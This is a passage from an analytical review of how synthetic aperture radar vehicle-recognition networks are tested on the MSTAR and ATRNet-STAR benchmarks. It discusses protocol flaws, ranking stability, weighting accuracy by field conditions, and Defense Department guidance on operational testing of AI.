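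| Method | Standard | 30° | Configuration | Version | Standard, quarter circle | 30°, quarter circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 97.9% | 61.7% | 86.7% | 86.5% | 76.8% | 37.9% |
| A-ConvNets | 98.9% | 62.2% | 88.8% | 87.8% | 79.3% | 41.5% |
| MS-CVNets | 98.4% | 71.3% | 92.3% | 93.1% | 84.0% | 52.9% |
| VSFA | 99.2% | 79.0% | 95.5% | 96.1% | 88.6% | 66.7% |
| LDSF | 99.3% | 77.7% | 96.3% | 97.7% | 91.1% | 67.7% |

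ResNet18 and A-ConvNets use only the strength of the echoes, while MS-CVNets also uses their phase. VSFA and the paper's own method, LDSF, link the scattering centres into a graph.

The scores are far below those of the conventional tests. On the version test, A-ConvNets misclassified 12% of the chips, almost nine times the 1.4% that Chen and colleagues reported for the same network, vehicles and number of chips. Part of the difference is probably due to using ten classes instead of four, which makes it possible to misclassify a T72 as a T62.

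Differences in training probably also explain part of the gap between published scores. *Physics Inspired Hybrid Attention* quotes 99.25% for A-ConvNets on the conventional standard test but measured 86.95% on the first once-for-all test, which has the same ten target types and the same two-degree change of angle. The paper takes such low scores as a sign that its protocol is more rigorous. For this test, though, the training is a more likely cause, since the researchers used 90% of the 17° chips and made no altered copies of them. Xiong and colleagues also followed the once-for-all idea and made no altered copies, yet their A-ConvNets scored 98.9% on nearly the same test, about 12 points higher.

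To measure the effect of the longer list of answers, one could take a network trained on ten types and ignore its scores for the six types missing from the 30° test. Any gain in accuracy would come from the shorter list alone.

Xiong and colleagues' configuration test also shares a tank with their training set. T72 number A64 appears in training at 17° and in the test, which uses chips at both 15° and 17°. If the lists are accurate, 298 of the 2,703 test chips (11%) are also training chips. The direct effect on accuracy is small. Even if A-ConvNets classified all 298 correctly, its accuracy on the rest would be 87.4%, compared with 88.8% on the full test. But the network has also trained on a second T72, which the usual configuration test doesn't allow, and the radar imaged that tank in Florida, like most of the test tanks.

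### Training on part of the circle

The once-for-all protocol still trains a network on every side of each vehicle, so most standard test chips have a close neighbour in the training set. Xiong and colleagues' second protocol, "less-for-more", removes this advantage by limiting training to 270°, 180° or 90° of the circle, while the test chips still come from all directions.

Limiting the training views to a quarter of the circle separates methods that score nearly the same on the standard test. The ten methods score within 1.4 points of each other on that test when trained on views from all sides, but range from 77% to 91% when trained on the limited views.

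The protocol limits training to a quarter of the circle, which also cuts the number of chips to about a quarter. Training on the same number of chips, spread around the whole circle, would show how much of the drop in score comes from the missing directions. The once-for-all paper ran a similar test, drawing 10%, 30% or 50% of the chips at random. With 30% of the chips, A-ConvNets scored 87.7% on the first test, compared with 79.3% in the quarter-circle version. The difference is consistent with missing directions lowering the score, but the two papers trained the network differently.

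The scores also include test chips from the quarter that the network was trained on. If the test chips are spread evenly and ResNet18 keeps its usual 97.9% in that quarter, its accuracy in the other three quarters must be about 70%. On ATRNet-STAR, ResNet18 trained on 60° of the circle scored 14.9% in the remaining 300°. After correcting for chance, the two scores are 0.66 and 0.13, which are almost as far apart.

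Finer distinctions between 40 types must account for some of that, and the sector is narrower. MSTAR's background may also help, because the patch of grass around a vehicle could look much the same in radar images taken from every side. Running the quarter-circle test with the vehicles masked out would show how much the background helps.

### Does the standard ranking carry over?

If the best program on the standard test were also the best under extended conditions, the differences between protocols would matter less. Rank correlation measures this. For n methods, let d be the difference between a method's rank on one test and its rank on the other. Then

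ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

The result is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. With ten methods, unrelated orders give a value above 0.65 or below −0.65 about one time in 20. The table gives the result for the ten methods that Xiong and colleagues tested on MSTAR and for the ten networks in Liu and colleagues' benchmark on ATRNet-STAR.

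| Data | Extended condition | Rank correlation with the standard test |
|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | Depression angle (30°) | 0.76 |
| MSTAR | Configuration | 0.78 |
| MSTAR | Version | 0.65 |
| ATRNet-STAR | Depression angle | 0.92 |
| ATRNet-STAR | Band | 0.92 |
| ATRNet-STAR | Polarisation | 0.85 |
| ATRNet-STAR | Scene | 0.10 |
| ATRNet-STAR | Aspect angle | −0.24 |

The standard ranking is a fair guide to performance at a new depression angle, band or polarisation, but it doesn't predict performance in a new scene or from a new aspect (a different side of the vehicle). The negative correlation for aspect depends on one network, ViT, which came last on the standard test and first on new aspects. Without ViT the correlation is 0.05, so the negative figure isn't good evidence that the ranking reverses.

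On MSTAR, the order of methods on the standard test carries over only moderately to the extended tests, partly because the standard scores are so close together. A-ConvNets beat MS-CVNets by half a point on the standard test but lost to it by nine points at 30°. The standard test predicts the order better when it is made harder by training on views from only a quarter of the circle. The ranking of the same ten methods on this harder test has a correlation of 0.94 with the 30° test, 0.98 with the configuration test and 0.87 with the version test. Those three tests all used training views from the full circle. The ten methods are one set from one laboratory, but the result suggests that the standard test predicts poorly because it is too easy, and not only because its conditions are different.

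These correlations also use the published scores without adjustment, although the scores depend on who trained the network. The clearest case is the scene split of ATRNet-STAR, where SARATR-X led ConvNeXt by three points in Liu and colleagues' benchmark but trailed it by six in Shaya's study, even though both used the same training images, test images and list of answers.

*On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (2025) provides a third set of results for SARATR-X. Its reproduction scored two to seven points above the benchmark's figures on every split. On the standard split, accuracy rose from 96.4% to 99.2%, which removes more than three-quarters of the errors. On the depression split, it rose from 39.9% to 45.1%. ConvNeXt scored 43.1% on that split in the benchmark, so retraining SARATR-X alone is enough to reverse the order of the two networks.

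The same paper compares SARATR-X with AFRL-DINOv2, a network trained first on photographs and then on radar images. Both scored 99.2% on the standard split, but AFRL-DINOv2 led by 3.6 points on new scenes. Because one team trained both networks on the same splits, this comparison is more informative than comparing either score with one from another paper.

### What papers could report

Several of these problems have simple remedies. One is to train each network several times from different random starting weights and publish the spread. On the mixed-angle test of the once-for-all protocol, the paper's best design averaged 66.1% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points. The same network without the paper's new component averaged 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the network without the component would score higher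 in about three in ten comparisons based on a single run of each. Shaya uses three runs throughout, which is enough to reveal a spread of this size but not to measure it well.

Choosing the final version of a network without looking at the test data is harder under extended conditions. Shaya and the once-for-all paper both hold back some training images to make this choice. Those images come from the training condition, so they can't show which version will do best at 45° or in a wood. Researchers who choose with the test images will get higher scores, but they are using information from a condition that is supposed to be new.

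The rule should also apply to any earlier training without labels. *XuanJian-DINOSAR* (2026) describes a network that learns general features from public radar images before it learns any classes. The paper excludes test images and their near-duplicates from this first stage. When several chips come from one larger image, it checks for overlap in the larger image, so that neighbouring patches don't end up in both the first-stage training data and the test set. Without such a rule, a scene counted as new may already have been in the network's training data. For example, the initial training of SARATR-X-v2 covered all five scenes of ATRNet-STAR.

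For angle tests, Shaya recommends stating how far the test angle is from the closest training angle, and whether all the training sets were the same size. Papers should also give the angles themselves, since the same gap can lower scores more at steep angles.

Shaya also recommends publishing the vehicle-only and background-only controls with every accuracy figure, along with the size of the mask and, if the vehicles are not centred, the position-only control. The once-for-all protocol would limit the extra training this requires, because one network trained on backgrounds and one trained on vehicles could be used for all the extended tests, whereas the conventional approach needs a new pair for each test.

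## Do the extended protocols resemble the conditions a fielded system would meet?

An extended test measures a recognition system's accuracy in one set of conditions. Someone deciding whether to rely on the system needs to know what share of vehicles it will identify correctly over many real flights. That share depends on the system's accuracy in each condition and on how often each condition occurs. Public benchmarks cover only some of these conditions, and the mix of conditions in them reflects how the images were collected, so it doesn't show how common each condition is in the field.

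### Accuracy in the field is a weighted average

Let c stand for a complete set of conditions, such as a T72 with fuel drums and a turned turret, on wet grass, at a depression angle of 30°. If a share w(c) of the vehicles that a system meets are in condition c, and the system names a share a(c) of those correctly, its accuracy in the field is

A = Σ w(c) · a(c),

where the weights w(c) add up to 1.

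The weights can matter as much as the accuracies. The table below combines Shaya's results for the network trained at 30° on ATRNet-STAR with three invented patterns of flying.

| Depression angle | Accuracy | Equal use | Mostly 30° | Mostly steep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 58.5% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 30° | 87.8% | 25% | 70% | 15% |
| 45° | 71.0% | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| 60° | 30.0% | 25% | 5% | 50% |
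| Weighted average | | 61.8% | 79.5% | 52.4% |

The network is the same in all three columns. If nothing is known about the weights, the four results show only that the average lies between 30.0% and 87.8%.

The weights can also change which of two networks scores higher. If the four angles are used equally, the network trained at 45° averages 62.5%, slightly more than the one trained at 30°. If most flights are at 30°, the 45° network averages 70.5%, nine points less than the 30° network.

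The 79.5% is probably too high, because the held-back chips used for the 30° figure are likely to include near-duplicates of training chips. If accuracy on new images at 30° were 70%, the weighted average would fall to 67.0%. An error in the figure for the most common condition changes the average by almost as much.

### Why a narrow test can still be useful

If a system names 60% of vehicles correctly on operations, that average doesn't show whether the errors come from the angle, the ground, the vehicles or all three. An extended test that changes little besides the angle can show that the reference library needs images at 45°, so its owners know what to add. Another laboratory can also repeat the test on the same chips ten years later, which isn't possible with a day of operations.

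The MSTAR programme drew up its list of conditions in 1996 while trying to build a working system. Dudgeon's 1998 list of what makes vehicles hard to recognise includes many of the same conditions, such as articulation, attached equipment and occlusion. The two lists are probably not independent, since both came out of US defence research on the same problem, but they reflect what people close to such systems expected to go wrong.

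Failure on an extended test is more informative than success, because a program that can't recognise a tank with a turned turret in an open field is unlikely to manage it under trees, but one that succeeds in the open may still fail there. Mossing and Ross, who ran some of the first such tests, warned that the tests did not cover the real battlefield problem.

### Which conditions are missing

The next table sets Dudgeon's sources of variation against the measured images in the two main public data sets, MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR.

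| What can vary in the field | What the public images contain |
|---|---|
| Turned turrets, open hatches | Three MSTAR vehicles, at 30° and 45° |
| Fuel drums | The T62 and five T72s in MSTAR |
| Toolboxes, cables, shovels, wheel chocks | Not among MSTAR's labelled conditions |
| Military trucks loaded or empty, with or without a canvas roof | One MSTAR truck, in one state |
| Camouflage netting | None listed |
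| Vehicles near buildings or trees | Civilian vehicles in ATRNet-STAR |
| Vehicles parked close together | None listed; each chip is centred on a single vehicle |
| Vehicles in motion | None listed |

Motion would change the image a great deal. In SAR, a vehicle's position along the flight path is calculated from the way its distance from the radar changes, so the vehicle's own movement shifts where it appears. The displacement is Rv/V, where R is the distance to the vehicle, v its speed towards or away from the radar and V the aircraft's speed. At a distance of 10 km, with the aircraft flying at 100 m/s, a truck moving towards the radar at 1 m/s appears 100 m from its true position. The motion may also smear its image. Zhou and colleagues limit their survey to static images and leave moving targets to specialised reviews. They do include electronic jamming among the conditions a system should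 withstand, which the usual public tests also lack.

Even the conditions that the benchmarks include appear at only a few settings. The public MSTAR release contains images at nine depression angles between 15° and 45°, but only the metal test object SLICY appears at all nine. Wise and colleagues count no vehicle images at 16°, 29°, 31°, 43° or 44°. For a radar operating at a 37° depression angle, a user would have to guess the accuracy from the three-class results, where the median was 98.7% at 30° and 74.4% at 45°. Linear interpolation gives 87%, but the true figure could be near 98% if accuracy holds until 40° and then drops, or near 75% if it drops just after 30°.

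The collection sites are a more serious weakness. When Wise and colleagues designed their test package, they assumed that the difference between the Alabama and Florida collections was not a significant operating condition, and they ignored it when dividing the data. That was reasonable in 2003, but it looks much less safe now that networks scoring 76–96% in familiar scenes have scored 13–34% in new ones.

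In their tables, the articulated images also come from different scenes of the Florida collection than the ordinary images of the same vehicles. Training on the ordinary images and testing on the articulated ones may therefore change the ground as well as the turret's position.

The objection that benchmark vehicles are always centered in the chip is less serious, since training on shifted chips takes almost no effort. There is no similarly easy way to produce images of a tank under a net.

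### When several conditions change at once

A tank in the field may have a turned turret, extra fuel drums and unfamiliar ground beneath it, and the radar may see it from a new angle. Most extended tests try to change just one of these conditions. Their results would be enough to predict the combined effect if each change reduced the number of correct answers by a fixed proportion, regardless of the other changes.

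Xiong and colleagues tested a new depression angle and missing aspect angles on MSTAR, both separately and together, which allows a rough check. ResNet18, for example, scored 97.9% on the standard test. Its accuracy fell to 63% of that score at a 30° depression angle, and to 78% of it when the training views covered only a quarter of the circle. If the two losses were independent, accuracy under both changes would be 63% × 78% = 49% of the standard score, or about 48%.

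| Method | 30° | Quarter circle | Both, if independent | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 61.7% | 76.8% | 48.4% | 37.9% |
| A-ConvNets | 62.2% | 79.3% | 49.9% | 41.5% |
| MS-CVNets | 71.3% | 84.0% | 60.9% | 52.9% |
| VSFA | 79.0% | 88.6% | 70.6% | 66.7% |
| LDSF | 77.7% | 91.1% | 71.3% | 67.7% |

With both changes at once, all five methods scored about 4 to 10 points lower than the calculation predicts. The prediction is crude because the 30° test contains four types of vehicle and the standard test ten. But Jones and Bhanu found a similar effect in simulations, where their early voting-based program did much worse with hidden bright spots once the turret had also turned. Single-change tests therefore probably overstate accuracy for scenes in which several things have changed.

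### Common vehicles and unknown ones

MSTAR's test set has roughly the same number of chips for most vehicle types. An army has more of some types than others, and a radar will also image civilian vehicles and types that aren't in the library.

Jones and Bhanu's turret test shows how the reliability of an answer depends on the mix of vehicles a system meets. Their program recognised all 98 T72 chips but also gave that name to 32 of the 254 chips of the BRDM2, which was not in its library, so 75% of its "T72" answers were right. With the same error rates, that figure would be about 99% if T72s outnumbered BRDM2s by ten to one, and 44% if the ratio were reversed.

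The standard MSTAR test can't reveal this problem because it contains no unknown vehicles. Adding some would be easy, for instance by training on seven of the ten types and using the other three as confusers. However, three types would be a small sample of everything on a road.

### The opponent can change the weights

People, unlike weather and terrain, respond to a recognition system. Dudgeon notes that an enemy may deliberately change a vehicle's configuration to alter its radar image, for example with radar-scattering camouflage nets.

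Suppose, with invented figures, that a system correctly identifies 90% of vehicles in the open and 30% of those under nets. If one vehicle in ten is under a net, its accuracy is 84%. If the opponent learns that nets work and covers eight in ten, accuracy falls to 42% with no change to the system. The same argument holds whenever an opponent can choose among conditions. A fixed set of weights for averaging accuracy across conditions, even one measured carefully in the last conflict, may be out of date in the next. The lowest accuracy among the conditions an opponent can easily create deserves at least as much attention as the average, and the public tests barely cover those conditions.

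### In some ways the field is easier

The extended tests also exclude help that a real system could have. A program trained on images taken at a depression angle of 17° has to identify a vehicle from a single image taken at 45°. In the field, an aircrew that knows its library covers only 17° may be able to make another pass and image the vehicle at a lower angle, if the terrain and air defences permit.

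Several looks at the same target also help. The median method in the three-class test is right about 74% of the time at 45°. If its errors were independent from one look to the next, at least two of three looks would be right 83% of the time. Looks from similar directions will share many of their errors, so the real gain would be smaller.

Dudgeon adds context, meaning prior information and data from other sensors. If other intelligence has already established that a unit has T72s and no T62s, the recogniser can drop the T62 from its list. A test that gives every program the same list of ten targets and one chip omits this information. The 74% may therefore be lower than a complete system would achieve at 45° in open country, even though other scores are too high because the tests lack nets, trees and unfamiliar ground.

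### Is there any evidence from operations?

Very little is public about how radar recognition systems perform in the field, and there appears to be no published record of how accurately they identify vehicles under different conditions. Armed forces have reason not to publish one, because an opponent could use it to learn which conditions to create. In a survey of about 260 works, Zhou and colleagues write that using such systems in real operations remains challenging.

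The closest thing to a public case is a test of an experimental target recognition program that Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described in December 2021. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program performed well when given data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said that the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but rated its own accuracy at 90%.

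The story fits the laboratory results on new angles and on confident errors, but it is weak evidence about radar, because Defense One doesn't name either sensor and the near-vertical view suggests that the second was not a SAR. A SAR's resolution on the ground becomes very coarse when it looks steeply down. At a depression angle of 80°, a resolution of 30 cm along the beam becomes 1.7 m on the ground.

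The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the account doesn't show which change caused the failure. It also omits the number of images, the exact score for the first condition and the definition of a correct answer. It is unclear whether the program was 90% confident on average or confident in 90% of cases.

The original report described an experimental program given a second set of data, so the result did not come from operations either. Military Times went further when it later wrote that the program scored about 25% "in real conditions". Journalists still use this example years later, which is a sign that little else is available.

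### Tests that change as they go

AdaptSAPS, the test package that Wise and colleagues released in 2003, was an early attempt to get closer to operational conditions. Because training data may not fully represent the operational task, they imagined a system that trains on limited data and is then deployed somewhere the data didn't prepare it for. Human analysts there check its images, perhaps with help from other sources, and feed their findings back to the system so that it can learn from its mistakes.

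The program under test has to report the probability that each chip contains a target before receiving the correct answer for that chip. The program learns when a new mission begins, but not what has changed. Wise and colleagues also stripped the image files of information that a fielded system wouldn't have, and asked users not to exploit what they knew about the sites and times of the MSTAR flights.

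The score takes confidence into account, which plain accuracy doesn't. It is

(E + 1 − D) / 2,

and lower is better. D is the chance that a randomly chosen target receives a higher reported probability than a randomly chosen non-target, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. To find E, the package sorts the chips by reported probability into five equal groups and compares the average report in each group with the share of chips that really contained targets. E is the typical size of the difference.

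In a mission where 40% of the chips contain targets, a program that reports 0.9 for every chip has D = 0.5 and E = 0.5, so it scores 0.5. A program that reports 0.4 for every chip is no better at telling targets from non-targets, but its reports match the proportion of targets, so E is close to zero and it scores about 0.25. A program like the one Simpson described would do badly on such a measure even without counting its wrong answers.

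Wise and colleagues score each quarter of a mission separately to see whether the program is improving, but a quarter has only 30 chips, or six in each of the five groups. If 40% of chips are targets, the share of targets in a group of six has a standard deviation of about √(0.4 × 0.6/6) = 0.2 by chance. The honest program's score would then be nearer 0.35 than 0.25. For this reason, Wise and colleagues warn against comparing scores from samples of different sizes. They say that missions with thousands of images would also be of interest.

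The feedback is also better than a real system is likely to get, because the package always supplies the true answer. Analysts in the field make mistakes, and they may look only at the chips that the program flagged, in which case the program would get no feedback on the targets it missed.

All the clutter chips come from the Alabama collection, while most of the T72s come from Florida. If the ground at the two sites looks different on radar, a program that receives feedback could learn to label chips showing Florida ground as targets, and improve from chip to chip without learning anything about tanks. It wouldn't learn this from the initial training chips, because the T72 and the clutter in them both come from Alabama. Hiding the site listed in the file header doesn't help if the program can recognise the site in the image.

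### Predicting accuracy in conditions nobody has tested

Nobody can collect images of every combination of conditions, so a model that predicts accuracy from the conditions would be valuable. Dudgeon reviewed attempts to build such models, which usually aim to find the limit that no recognition program could exceed under given conditions, rather than forecast one program's score on one data set. If two vehicles look identical to a radar, no algorithm can tell them apart from its images, so money is better spent on a new radar than on a better algorithm.

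Dudgeon describes two main approaches. The Bayesian one represents the variation in each vehicle's image as a probability distribution. In the simplest case, a program measures one quantity that averages μ₁ for one vehicle and μ₂ for another, with the same bell-shaped spread σ around both. If the two vehicles are equally common, the best possible program errs with a probability of

Q(|μ₁ − μ₂| / 2σ),

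where Q(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies more than z standard deviations above its mean. With averages 4σ apart, the error rate is Q(2) = 2.3%. If the vehicles then start to carry varied equipment that doubles the spread, it rises to Q(1) = 15.9%. The model has predicted accuracy in a new condition without a single image from it, provided that someone knows how much the equipment widens the spread.

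The other approach treats recognition as communication. The vehicle's identity is the message, and the radar and its processing are a noisy channel that loses part of it. Identifying one of ten equally common vehicles takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. If an image supplies only two bits, Fano's inequality implies that any program will be wrong at least 19% of the time. Trees or a coarser resolution reduce the number of bits and raise the minimum error.

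Both approaches need probability distributions. Dudgeon points out that modellers tend to assume bell-shaped distributions and independent sources of information to keep the mathematics manageable, but that these assumptions don't always describe the problem well enough. Complex backgrounds with many man-made objects are especially hard to represent this way.

A cruder alternative is to fit a curve to measured results. Shaya's average accuracies for networks trained at a single angle are 57.9% at a 15° gap and 39.3% at a 30° gap. For the network trained at 30°, these averages predict 57.9% at 45° and 39.3% at 60°, but the measured figures are 71.0% and 30.0%. The errors are large but in opposite directions, so the predicted average for equal use of the four angles is 60.7%, a point below the true one. A simple model may thus predict accuracy well for a broad mix of conditions but badly for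 any one of them. The check is also generous, because the averages include the results they are used to predict.

Simulation is the other way to fill the gaps. A researcher can draw an angle, a type of ground, a turret position and a set of fittings at random, compute the image, run the program on it and repeat this thousands of times. If the draws follow the frequencies expected in the field, the share of correct answers estimates the weighted average directly. With 10,000 independent images, the standard error is at most half a percentage point. That figure includes only sampling error, not errors in the simulated echoes, which can be large, as the turret experiments showed. The researcher also still needs a source for the field frequencies.

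### What official guidance asks for

The US military uses operational testing to find out how a system performs in the field. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes this as measuring whether representative users can accomplish a mission with the system, in conditions as close as possible to those expected in combat. By that definition, no MSTAR protocol is an operational test, because the protocols have only chips and labels, with no users or mission.

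The most specific public rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of systems that use AI. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, which most current radar recognition networks use. It distinguishes four sets of data. Developers train the program on the first set and tune it on the second, which comes from the same population as the first. They share the third with the testers to measure what the finished program can do. The fourth, the independent test set, has no images in common with the others, and the testers keep it from the developers.

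MSTAR's 17° chips can serve as the first two sets and its 15° chips as the third. Nothing in the public release can serve as the fourth, because every developer already has all of it. The extended tests have the same defect, no matter how they vary the vehicle or the angle.

The manual also requires the independent set to be operationally representative. The set must contain familiar and unfamiliar kinds of example and allow for erroneous inputs. It can include synthetic data, and it should grow over time. The testers have to define the whole range of conditions in which the system will operate and gather evidence of its performance across that range. For the weighted average, this means listing the conditions c and estimating a(c) for each, or at least justifying their expectations where they have no measurements.

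For the weights, the manual suggests using existing scenarios, such as those of defence planners. These reflect the planners' judgement of what a future conflict would look like, which may be the best source available before one begins. The manual also suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the operational environment. It gives these measures as examples and leaves testers to define what is adequate. The match to the operational environment is hard to measure when no friendly aircraft has yet been able to collect radar images there.

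Other official documents acknowledge the limits of testing. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because they are sensitive to small changes in the input and depend in complex ways on the training data. Both problems are familiar from MSTAR. The guidebook concludes that these factors make it harder to generalise from particular tests. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, likewise writes that dedicated operational tests alone are not enough for AI and that testers need data from a system's whole life.

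It is uncertain how fully the armed forces will carry this out. *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* reports that in May 2025 the Defense Secretary ordered the test office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential functions there. According to GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the department was also planning in March 2026 to revise its policies on testing weapon systems.

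The manual requires testers to support monitoring after a system enters service, and this may be the most direct way to measure accuracy in the field. A random sample of images from real missions contains the conditions in their true proportions, so nobody has to list them or guess how common each one is. If accuracy is around 80%, about 250 independent images are enough to estimate it to within five points. Establishing what each vehicle really was would take the most work, and may require another sensor or someone on the ground. Analysts would also have to check a random selection of images, including those where the system reported nothing. A condition that accounts for 5% of operations would appear only about 12 times in 250 images, so testers would still need a separate test to measure accuracy in that condition.
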